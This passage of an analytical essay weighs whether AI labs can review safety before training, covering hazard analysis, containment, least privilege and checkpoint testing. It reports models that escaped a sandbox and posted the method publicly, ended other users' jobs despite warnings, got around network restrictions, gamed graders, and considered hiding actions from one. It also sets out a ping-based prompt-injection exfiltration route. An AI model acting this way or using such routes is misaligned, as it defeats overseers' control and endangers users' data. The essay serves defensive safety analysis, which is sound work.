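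Carlucci and colleagues cite a delay of about 30 minutes before human review, which OpenAI has reported for its internal coding agents. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each type one command every ten seconds, or 180,000 commands in 30 minutes. If one command in 100,000 is destructive, the agents will type nearly two destructive commands, on average, before anyone looks at the first warning.

The lab doesn't know the true rate before training, but it knows the delay and can limit how fast the agents work. Carlucci and colleagues propose that if an agent acts faster than its overseers can respond, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output until the overseers catch up.

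### Turning ignorance into a requirement

Another of the eight hazards, that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy, directly concerns models that nobody can predict. Carlucci and colleagues derive three constraints from it. The safeguards must always be strong enough for what the model can actually do. If the model turns out to be too capable for them, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to uses that the existing ones can handle. If the mismatch has already led to losses, the company must halt the model, audit what it did, repair the harm, and validate the safeguards against the model's demonstrated capabilities before restarting it.

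The coding agent's lab may not know whether a month of training will teach its agent to break into other computers. Under these constraints, that uncertainty is a reason to treat each new checkpoint as more capable than the last until tests show otherwise, though someone who accepts Premise 1 might use it to justify skipping the review. Ladkin took a similar approach to the neural network in the airliner, counting missing evidence of safety as a reason not to use it.

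These constraints are easier to write than to satisfy. The lab still has to test the trained model, and testers may underestimate its abilities if they ask the wrong questions or if the model underperforms on purpose. STPA also has no formula for how large a safety margin to allow, although forecasts from smaller models could help. Before training, the lab can decide which tests it will run and what the agent may do until the results arrive.

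### Controls that weaken through ordinary use

STPA concentrates on unsafe commands, but safeguards can also weaken without anyone giving one. To look for this, Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which analysts study how small, normal variations in people's work can combine. They identified four patterns:

- Staff grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions and remove alerts that have never caught anything, while the number of code changes grows faster than reviewers can handle.
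- The company upgrades to a new model overnight but keeps a monitoring system that it adjusted for the old one.
- The agent writes more and more of the company's code and tests, so its own mistakes become part of the standard for judging its later work.
- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code, and checks whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently.

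These patterns are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues have not shown that they occur. FRAM requires analysts to observe how people actually work, but this study used documents about how they are supposed to work. The method also assumes that everyone involved is trying to do the job properly, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

### Treating the model as an unreliable part

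Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) point out in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that harms often described as "unintended consequences" of AI may have been foreseeable, even if nobody anticipated them. They tried a modified form of STPA on an app that uses a language model to recommend hiking trails. They treated the model as an unreliable part that might invent facts or ignore instructions, and looked for ways the rest of the system could reduce the harm.

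With help from GPT-4o, they listed 20 groups with an interest in the app, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. They then merged the hazards into 50. One hazard was that the app might recommend a trail in dangerous conditions or through a fragile habitat. A developer can prepare for this hazard without predicting which trail the model will choose.

Hong and colleagues also found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about ten system-level hazards. Several of the 50 hazards Hong and colleagues listed look more like missing features, such as the lack of a central dashboard. Developers could overlook the few most important hazards in a list this long. Hong and colleagues did not test their list against harms that later occurred, so their example shows that developers can foresee many possible problems, but it doesn't show how many they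 would miss.

Rismani and colleagues also applied STPA to narrow AI systems. Their case studies in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which Mylius cites, show how unsafe control actions could lead to losses. When the controller is a neural network, though, analysts can't simply read its rules to find out why it might give an unsafe command.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by analysing an already trained agent and finding the causes by experiment. The example is a simulated delivery drone that must fly around a tree. The drone succeeded in every test flight with no wind or a light breeze, in 95% of flights at a wind speed of 4.5 metres per second, in 55% at 9 and in 40% at 18.

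This partly supports the argument for training first, because Senczyszyn and colleagues did not derive these success rates from the drone's design. But choosing which conditions to vary, such as wind, sensor noise and delayed responses, did not require the final weights. They also set a minimum distance of 0.25 metres from obstacles. The drone came closer than that in calm air even though it completed every flight, so its success rate alone would not have revealed the hazard.

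Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the drone was safe in conditions close to those it was trained in, including winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. That seems generous, since they had listed coming too close to an obstacle as a hazard. They also tested only 20 flights in calm air, and a drone that fails one flight in ten has about a 12% chance of completing 20 in a row. They planned to retrain the drone in stronger winds but did not report the results.

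### Objections to STPA

One objection is that the results depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. For example, an analyst of the coding agent who forgets the backup launcher will miss one cause of the unwanted restart. Carlucci and colleagues reply that the method makes each judgement visible, so others can check it. The lab could also ask two teams to work separately and compare their diagrams, although both might overlook the same thing.

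The method also produces no probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards, because the public record contains no data on how often the problems occur. Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best available approach when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. Expert judgement is reasonable for deciding what to fix, and a lab can rank hazards by how serious the resulting losses could be. But the lack of probabilities leaves a serious gap when the lab has to decide whether to go ahead, because STPA could not supply the evidence of very low risk that Ladkin wanted for the airliner.

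There is also little evidence that STPA prevents AI accidents. Leveson and Thomas, the method's leading advocates, report that in every comparison with older methods, analysts using STPA found all the causes the older methods found, and more, at lower cost. The AI studies list possible accidents but don't show that a company had fewer of them after using the method, partly because few AI companies seem to have tried it. Mylius found that the companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasts, but described no systematic way to find hazards. Mylius proposes a trial in which one or two people analyse a single threat, compare their results with the company's existing list, and record the cost.

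The most important objection for Premise 2 is that STPA may depend on some idea of what the model can do. An analyst who has never considered that an agent might persuade an engineer to lift a safety hold would treat the hold as secure. Under the handbook's method, analysts assume the worst case and list an unsafe command even if a safeguard already exists. This works well when the worst case has clear limits, as it does for an agent on an isolated machine, but less well when nobody knows what the worst case includes. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used STPA to classify the ways people could lose control of an AI system. They left open whether their framework would apply to systems at least as capable as people, and they did not cover systems that change their own training.

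An analyst can sometimes guard against a danger without knowing how it works. Carlucci and colleagues list one hazard in which the system under evaluation has influenced its own training data, tests or monitoring. A lab that already kept earlier models' output out of its training data would have had some protection against subliminal learning before anyone discovered it. However, Carlucci and colleagues wrote their list after the discovery, so it does not show that analysts would have thought of this precaution in time.

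Premise 2 is closest to true when few controls separate the model's output from the loss. If someone asks a chatbot about a medicine and follows its advice alone at home, the control structure contains little more than the developer, the model and the user. The developer can add warnings or block some questions, but much of the hazard depends on what the model says. The coding agent's commands pass through machines, permission checks and people before they reach a customer's database, so the lab can intervene at many more points.

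## Safeguards that do not depend on predicting behaviour

Disconnecting the coding agent's machine from the live database protects the database's records even from commands nobody has imagined. This contradicts Premise 3, that nobody can guard against a hazard nobody can identify. When engineers do not fully understand a component, they often limit what it can affect. They still need to make predictions, but mainly about the component's surroundings, which they built themselves.

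### The reactor containment building

A containment building encloses a nuclear reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Status of Advanced Containment Systems for Next Generation Water Reactors* (1994) calls it the last barrier in "defence in depth", the practice of placing several safeguards one behind another. It is meant to hold in radioactive material whether a pipe bursts or an operator makes a mistake. Its designers need to know how much heat, pressure and radioactive material an accident could release, but not which accident will happen.

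According to a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, experts were confident that the containment around early, small reactors would hold even if the core melted through its steel vessel. In the late 1960s, manufacturers began designing plants of up to 1,000 megawatts, although operating experience came from units of about 200 megawatts or less. Larger cores give off more heat after they shut down, and the manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. In October 1967, a task force reported that a melting core could breach the containment if the emergency cooling failed.

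Regulators then had to rely more heavily on emergency cooling, which engineers had barely tested. In small-scale experiments in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core, though the equipment differed a good deal from a real reactor.

Containment therefore requires an upper limit on how severe accidents can be, but not a list of possible accidents. If that limit rises, an unchanged barrier can become inadequate. Engineers can test the barrier without waiting for an accident. From the early 1980s, the NRC sponsored experiments that loaded large models of containment buildings until they failed. Similarly, the coding agent's lab can hire people to try to break out of the isolated machines before the agent exists.

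### Least privilege and isolation

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes that engineers treat an agent's model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the permissions its task requires. A reference monitor, which is software outside the model, checks every request against a written policy and blocks any that the policy does not allow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends enforcing the list of permitted tools in the same way, so that the agent cannot use any other tool, regardless of what it has read or decided.

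Let A be the set of actions that the monitor permits. The model f(x; θ) can request anything, but only requests in A take effect. If no sequence of actions in A can delete a live record, the agent cannot delete one, for any θ. This argument does not depend on the final weights, so the lab can complete it before training, and undecidability is no obstacle. Tightening the policy also has a predictable effect because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, removing an action from A can never make a blocked action possible again. Retraining a model to correct one fault does not guarantee that faults corrected earlier will stay corrected.

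The weak point is the claim that no sequence of permitted actions can do the damage. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown computers, but it ran `ping` without asking because its designers had overlooked that `ping` could send data too. This command checks whether another computer responds, and it first looks up that computer's name over the network. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent put a secret key into the name, and the lookup would then send the key to an attacker.

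The same paper analyses eleven attacks on agents, including this one. In all eleven, information could flow where it should not have. The paper argues that established security principles could have prevented such attacks, although it is easier to name the missing rule once an attack is known. The break-in at Hugging Face also exploited a route that OpenAI's isolation had left open.

Isolation has to let the coding agent's output through, because the agent's purpose is to produce code that other people will run. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent that is not allowed to download a malicious package could mention the package in its code and wait for the user to install it. Isolation can therefore protect the lab during training much better than it protects customers afterwards.

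### Separating instructions from data

An agent that reads a stranger's bug report may follow an instruction in it, such as a request to upload the password file. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Databases avoid a similar problem by receiving commands and users' text through separate channels, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) explains. A language model receives everything as a single stream of tokens, and according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), no widely adopted method separates instructions from data inside the model.

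CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, makes the separation outside the model:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and answers the program's questions about it. The planning model never sees the answers.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, labels each piece of data with its source, and refuses to send data where the policy forbids.

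A bug report cannot add an upload step to a program that has none. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that in such designs an injection can only make an answer wrong. A malicious report could still cause the answer to name the wrong file as the source of the bug.

Wrong answers can also leak secrets if the labels track data but not the program's choices. Suppose the program sends one of two harmless messages, depending on an answer from the second model. An attacker who controls the answer can make the choice of message reveal one yes-or-no fact about a private file. Twenty such choices could distinguish among about a million possibilities.

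*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, the most widely used test of this kind, and still completed many of the tasks. But only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan based on what it finds along the way. Li, Wen and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require this, averaging about seven steps, and combined them with attacks to make 560 security tests. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks because it had to commit to a plan before seeing the information it needed. Almost all of the ten defences in the study either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work.

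The comparison of defences used GPT-4o, which is an old model. A better planner could prepare for more possibilities, but it still could not follow a useful instruction that the design prevents it from reading. This is a serious limitation for a coding agent, whose next step usually depends on the last error message. The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer for a software agent shows it other people's code only as a strictly formatted summary, for example with method names of at most 30 characters, so the agent loses the explanations and examples programmers normally rely on. Garby (2026) notes in *The LLMbda Calculus* that systems that track information in this way often relax their own guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine those exceptions.

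CaMeL is designed to protect a trustworthy planning model from hostile text. If training has made the planning model itself behave badly, the fixed plan offers no protection because that model wrote it, so the policy checks are the only safeguard left.

### Limits on spending, speed and irreversible actions

The lab can also limit how much harm an agent does before anyone notices. An agent with a budget of $500 per task cannot waste more than that, whatever its reasons. But 1,000 copies could spend $500,000, so the lab also needs a limit on total spending. If a delete command only moves records to a holding area for 30 days, staff can reverse a deletion they never foresaw. This works if somebody notices within the 30 days and the agent cannot empty the holding area.

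Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest hardware with a built-in time limit, a remote throttle or an off-switch, and permission to operate that expires unless the system passes a new check. For some systems, stopping is dangerous. A self-driving car, for example, needs a backup controller that can bring it safely to a halt.

Such limits work best when harm builds up over many actions. A single message containing a customer's password does its damage at once, and the lab cannot undo the disclosure. The lab therefore has to work out in advance which actions it cannot reverse, and restrict those more tightly.

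### Protecting the weights and removing knowledge

All these safeguards are external to the model, so anyone who copies the weights can run it without them. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall every copy. The lab can make theft harder by limiting how fast data can leave its computers. If the weights occupy 200 gigabytes and the computers that store them can send out only one gigabyte a day, a thief using that connection would need 200 days, whether the thief is a person or the model itself. Compressing the weights would shorten the time, and the limit does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

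Developers can also try to make a stolen or published model less dangerous by removing hazardous information from its training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering out documents related to biological threats. A program flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. In some runs, a small classifier then reviewed part of the flagged text and restored documents it labelled harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

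The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the removed subjects by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer could usually undo safeguards that developers had added after pretraining. A determined attacker could train for longer, but might struggle to collect enough good text.

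The filtered models could still find dangerous information in a passage supplied with the question. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, reduced this problem. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text. It would not stop the coding agent from emptying test files, and an agent that repairs security flaws needs to understand them. Filtering also requires someone to name the dangerous subject, so it is a weaker answer to Premise 3 than isolation. It also works only if the model cannot work out the missing facts from the remaining data. Results from models of this size are weak evidence of whether a much more capable model could do so.

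### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to come with a numerical guarantee of safety, as bridges and aircraft parts do. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. One of their examples is an AI that translates a program from the older programming language C into Rust.

| Component | What it must supply | In the translation example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain | The inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do |
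| Safety specification | A precise statement of which effects are acceptable | The new program does the same as the old one and has none of the specified kinds of security flaw |
| Verifier | A proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure | A proof that the new program meets the specification |

A verifier can check each of the AI's outputs before it takes effect and reject any that it cannot show to be safe. This guarantee does not depend on how developers trained the AI or on whether anyone can interpret it.

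Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, objects that even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle (*Formal Verification is Overrated*, 2024, a talk giving personal views). This is a strong objection to proving things about the network itself, but a weaker one to checking outputs one at a time, because a translated program may be far smaller than the model that wrote it.

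Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the real world. Engineers might do better to ask directly what they are worried about and why it would or would not happen. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

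A formula of theirs shows how much accuracy this requires. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this comes to only 37%. A 99% guarantee requires ε to be about 0.00001. It is hard to see how anyone could establish such a figure for a world model that includes customers and attackers.

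The choice of specification matters just as much. Hatfield-Dodds criticizes a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. Such proofs might require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention an easier target, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is much more realistic because the specification can be a list. But Premise 3 still applies, since the list will not include a pathogen that nobody has thought of.

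Some supporters of verification would use AI to write verified software instead of building general agents, but Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to outperform such software on many tasks. Restricting AI to the role of a tool would not last either, because anyone can repeatedly ask a tool for the best next action and carry it out, a process that the guarantee on the tool would not cover.

For the coding agent, formal proof is probably most useful for small pieces of ordinary software around the model, such as the reference monitor. Dalrymple and colleagues expect partial successes of this kind to be valuable even if their most ambitious plans fail. Hatfield-Dodds supports verification as one method among several.

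### When the agent outgrows its limits

Suppose security specialists attack the coding agent's isolated machine for two weeks and find no way out. Their failure is good evidence that the machine will contain an agent less skilled than they are at finding flaws, but much weaker evidence that it will contain one that training has made more skilled.

The number of attempts matters too. Suppose the agents try a million times during training to get around some restriction, perhaps only because it keeps them from passing a test. If each attempt has a one in a billion chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one escape is about 0.1%. If training makes each attempt a thousand times more likely to succeed, that chance rises to about 63% on the same machine.

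The lab can also make people part of the barrier by requiring an engineer to approve any exception to the agent's permissions. This may work for an agent that makes a few clear requests, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. An agent that learns to write persuasive requests could win approval without finding any flaw in the software. If nobody can grant exceptions during a run, persuasion is much less useful to the agent, but engineers also cannot help when it has a legitimate need for one.

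Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, partly from the halting problem, that nobody can completely contain a superintelligent AI, but still recommends imperfect safeguards. A more practical objection is that a capable enough agent will find some mistake in whatever contains it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that recent breaches resulted from incomplete security and do not show that containment is inherently ineffective. That may be true of every breach so far, but engineers could say the same after any future one. A lab that relies on containment needs some reason to think its staff will find the mistakes before the agent does.

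Premise 3 is therefore partly right. The lab can guard against a command it has never imagined, but it needs a rough upper limit on the agent's abilities. It can make that limit part of the plan before training. For example, it might approve the isolated machines only for agents that fail a set of break-in exercises, and require stronger isolation or a halt once an agent starts to pass them. The lab could use results from smaller agents to estimate when that will happen.

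Strict isolation is a relatively minor restriction during training, because the tasks come with their own code and tests. Cutting off the internet may even improve training, since the agents that Zarov and colleagues studied used it to download finished repairs. Isolation becomes much more restrictive once customers want the agent to read documentation, install packages and change live systems. Each new permission makes the agent more useful but gives the lab another channel to secure.

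## Testing checkpoints during training

The plan to strengthen the isolated machines once the coding agent starts passing break-in exercises works only if the lab runs those exercises during training. This is easy because training happens in small steps, and engineers can stop between any two of them. They save a checkpoint, test a copy, and then either resume or go back to an earlier checkpoint and change something. To resume exactly, they also save the training algorithm's state, such as its position in the data. If the lab tests the agent every week and finds a new fault, it can return to the last checkpoint without the fault and lose about a week of training.

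A lab can therefore also review safety during training. Testing a partly trained model doesn't refute Premise 1 (that nobody can derive behaviour before training), because the testers observe the behaviour instead of deriving it. But the lab can use a review before training to decide when to test, which result should stop the run and who may restart it, without knowing the final weights.

### Effective compute and the safety margin

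Developers often measure progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a developer that uses three times as much computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient, which increases effective compute ninefold.

The evaluation interval is the amount of effective compute or time a developer allows between tests. The warning threshold is the test result at which the developer must act, and the safety margin is the gap between that result and the level the developer considers dangerous.

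Suppose a lab trains a new model until its effective compute is 100 times that of the last model the lab fully tested. If the lab tests at every fourfold increase, it will test checkpoints at 4, 16 and 64 times the older model's effective compute, and then the finished model at 100 times. If the run lasts 100 days at a constant rate, those tests fall on days 4, 16, 64 and 100. The longest gap is the 48 days between days 16 and 64, when the model is already quite capable.

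Whether that gap is safe depends on how fast an ability can rise. Let D be the dangerous score on a test, W the warning threshold, and g the largest rise the lab thinks possible between two tests. A model that scores just below W on one test could score almost W + g by the next. To get a warning in time, the lab needs

W ≤ D − g.

Suppose the lab considers a model dangerous if it can break into 50% of its practice targets. If the score can rise by at most 15 percentage points between tests, the lab can set its threshold for acting at 35%. If it can rise by 45 points, the threshold has to be 5%. If it can rise by more than 50 points, no threshold works, because even a model that scores zero could become dangerous before the next test.

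The lab can then test more often. Testing at every doubling would mean six tests before the end of the run, and testing at every 20% increase would mean 25. More frequent testing helps if the ability grows steadily between the original tests, but helps much less if nearly all the growth happens in a day or two. If it doesn't help enough, the lab has to install the safeguards for a dangerous model before it continues.

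A realistic margin also has to cover delays and mistakes. If the ability can rise by d points while the lab waits for results, and the testers may underestimate the model by u points, then

W ≤ D − g − d − u.

If the rise between tests is 15 points, the delay is worth 5 and the underestimate is 10, the threshold falls from 35% to 20%. The lab has to estimate all three numbers. Forecasts from smaller models can help, but they are least reliable for abilities those models lack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

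### How AI companies dropped fixed intervals

The first safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set testing intervals as fixed multiples of effective compute. METR's comparison of the three policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, reports that they typically called for tests during training as well as before and after deployment. The latest versions, including Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), no longer use fixed multiples, and the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI doesn't set one either.

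| Policy | Earlier fixed interval | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Every fourfold increase, and every three (later six) months | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly riskier models |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Whenever effective compute more than doubles | Tests before deployment, with frequent automated testing |
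| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Tests on selected checkpoints, with alert thresholds |
| EU Code of Practice | None | Tests at trigger points that each company chooses and justifies |

Anthropic explains its earlier changes in most detail. Its 2023 policy required a sixfold safety margin, measured in effective compute. With tests at every fourfold increase, this left a factor of 1.5 for delays and mistakes. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but dropped the sixfold margin, because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. It also replaced the three-month interval with six months of accumulated improvements made after pretraining. The three-month schedule had forced staff to keep running tests when they could have been improving them.

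Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the fourfold interval. The policy's list of changes calls that version a comprehensive rewrite and gives no specific reason for dropping the interval. More generally, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It also argues that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers might set the pace.

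Version 3.4, from July 2026, bases the schedule on publication dates and on how a model is used. For example, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed. A 100-day training run could begin and end between two risk reports. Anthropic still tests models during training, but outsiders can no longer learn from the policy how much a model can improve before the next test.

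Testing at regular intervals is also of little use unless a bad result leads to action. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It now promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

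OpenAI's April 2025 revision relies more on automated tests that staff can repeat as models change. It calls for safeguards before deployment if a model reaches a "High" level of capability, and during development if it reaches a "Critical" one.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind promised to test its most powerful models "regularly". Its current framework comes closest to the calculation above. After a round of post-training, staff check selected checkpoints for significant new capabilities. Google sets alert thresholds to warn when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and may test more often or change the thresholds if progress speeds up. This is a sensible way to choose a margin, since a fixed interval can become too long when g increases, but outsiders cannot check the margin because Google adjusts it privately.

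An alert also doesn't necessarily stop a run. When a model reaches a critical level, Google requires adequate security for its weights but does not require deployment safeguards before development continues.

The EU Code keeps more of the original idea. Signatories must describe in advance the points at which they will run lighter tests, and may base these points on time, training compute or stage of development. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard risk management also sets criteria early, by deciding how much risk is acceptable before anyone identifies or analyses the risks. If a lab chooses its threshold only after seeing a model's score, it can always choose one that the model has not reached.

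A company can also act on a threshold before any model has crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. Anthropic based its decision on its rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, because waiting for a test result might have left too little time to prepare.

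### What tests during training caught and missed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives an unusually detailed account of a real training run. The company gave the model only to selected partners, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Early signs during training had suggested it would be very capable. Staff could normally use a new model as soon as its training results looked acceptable, but Anthropic ran 24 hours of alignment tests on this one before letting them use it.

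A team ran about a dozen kinds of assessment in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Internal use began on February 24.

Anthropic then saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In one case, a researcher asked the model to end one test job, and it ended all similar jobs, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic acknowledges that the 24-hour review missed the most concerning behaviour. This behaviour was rare and tended to appear in long sessions, which the automated tests could not imitate well. The short deadline also encouraged the team to look for blatant faults.

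Records of the training itself had given some warning. Anthropic used an earlier model to summarize several hundred thousand training attempts, and researchers reviewed the summaries at many points during the run. The model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of attempts and succeeded in about 0.01%. A random sample would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of including at least one success.

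Anthropic writes that the cheating seen in training raised some concern, but that it wasn't clear how this would carry over to real use. Even so, its engineers changed the training several times in response to incidents, and the company has not seen equally severe misbehaviour from the final version. Premise 4, that testing reveals hazards in time to act, therefore holds up fairly well for the partners who received the final version, but less well for the staff and outside pilot users who had early versions.

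In a separate assessment, Anthropic reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while it was developing Mythos Preview. The company did not think the errors posed significant risks with this model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

Other developers have found problems during training. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon occasionally tried to game its grading. OpenAI has tried to make its tests of GPT-6 Astra more like real work by simulating its own staff's coding requests, and has used the results to forecast misbehaviour.

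### Signs inside the network

An ability can form inside a network before it shows in the network's answers. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found a clear example in a small transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network quickly memorized the pairs it trained on, but it did badly on all other pairs for thousands of passes through the data, and then improved abruptly.

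The researchers worked out how the finished network did the sum. It treated the numbers as angles. For some whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network calculated the sines and cosines of wa and wb, and combined them using a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The network then scored each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct remainder. It did this for a few values of k and added the scores.

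Nanda and colleagues then went back to the earlier checkpoints and removed every part of the output that did not come from this method. The error of the remaining output began to fall well before the full network improved on new pairs. The method had been forming gradually while the memorized answers hid its effect.

A lab that tracked this measure would have had an early warning. But the researchers could construct it only after they had trained a network and understood its method. Such a measure would be most useful to a lab that repeatedly trains similar models and can use each one to learn what to look for in the next. Large models are much harder to understand. Barez and colleagues write that methods for explaining networks have lagged behind the growth in the networks' capabilities, and warn that partial understanding can create false confidence.

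Some internal changes happen too late to warn of a new ability. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it then will follow it again. In language models, induction heads form abruptly early in training, at about the same time as the models become much better at using earlier text. They help explain this improvement, but a lab that saw them form would already have a model with the ability.

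Internal signs may be more useful for detecting tendencies that a model does not put into words. In a small number of Mythos Preview's training attempts, Anthropic found internal evidence that the model was considering how a grader would score its work, although its written reasoning did not mention this. In one case, it was considering how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions.

### Why a checkpoint can mislead

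A checkpoint from the middle of a run usually performs worse than a finished model trained with the same compute. Developers normally shrink the training steps towards the end of a run, which lets the weights settle and reduces the error. To compensate, the lab can copy a checkpoint, shrink the steps early, fine-tune the copy briefly and then test it. If this takes an extra 5% of the compute used so far, doing it at 4, 16 and 64 units in the hundredfold run would make the tests more realistic while adding only 4.2 units to a run of about 100.

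Effective compute is a poor guide to when the coding agent needs testing. If reinforcement learning adds 30% to the compute used for the starting model, a rule that requires a test after each fourfold increase would never require one during the run. But the agent could still go from emptying test files occasionally to doing it habitually. The lab should schedule tests by training steps or changes in test scores, and also test at the end of each stage of training.

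A model's ability can also increase without any change to its weights. In outside tests, an early version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would have taken an expert more than 10 hours. Performance kept improving up to the limit on how many tokens the model could use, so the results are a minimum estimate of its ability, and a lab has to test again if it gives a model better tools or more time. Scores are even harder to interpret when models recognize tests, and cheema complains that Anthropic provides little or no estimate of how this recognition changes its latest model's behaviour.

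Slow tests use up the safety margin. If a test takes five days while the hundredfold run continues, results from the checkpoint saved on day 4 arrive on day 9, when effective compute has risen by a factor of 2.25. For the checkpoint saved on day 64, the rise is only 8%. The lab can pause the run instead, but its expensive computers may then sit idle.

Anthropic ran quick automated tests for chemical and biological risks on several checkpoints of Mythos Preview and reported the highest scores. Expert tests and human trials were slower, so it ran them on one earlier checkpoint and used the automated results to argue that the released model had comparable abilities. This argument is reasonable if the automated tests measure the abilities that matter, but they could miss an improvement that only an expert would notice.

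In a technical report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, advises developers planning assessments to consider how long testing will realistically take, how dangerous the relevant capabilities are, how much larger the new model will be, and whether they could reverse a deployment.

A checkpoint can be hazardous before anyone finishes testing it. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from an isolated computer and send a message to a researcher. The model found a way onto the internet and sent the message, but it also posted details of its method on several public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. The weights were on a separate system, and Anthropic says the model did not show it could reach them. The coding agent will type commands from the first day of training, so the lab can't wait until the first test to isolate it.

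Pausing a run doesn't protect a dangerous checkpoint from theft, because the weights remain on the lab's computers. Suppose the lab needs 60 days to install stronger security and the model becomes worth stealing on day 64 of training. The work would have to begin by day 4, when the lab has tested only one very early checkpoint. If the lab can't rely on that test to give 60 days' notice, it should install the security before training begins.

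## How drug development reviews hazards before the effects are known

Drug developers usually can't work out from a molecule's structure everything it will do in a person. Regulators still review a drug's safety before the first human dose, although by the logic of Premises 1 and 3 such a review would be empty. They study evidence from laboratories and animals, as well as the trial plan, much of which is meant to limit the harm if the drug does something unexpected.

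### What regulators review before the first dose

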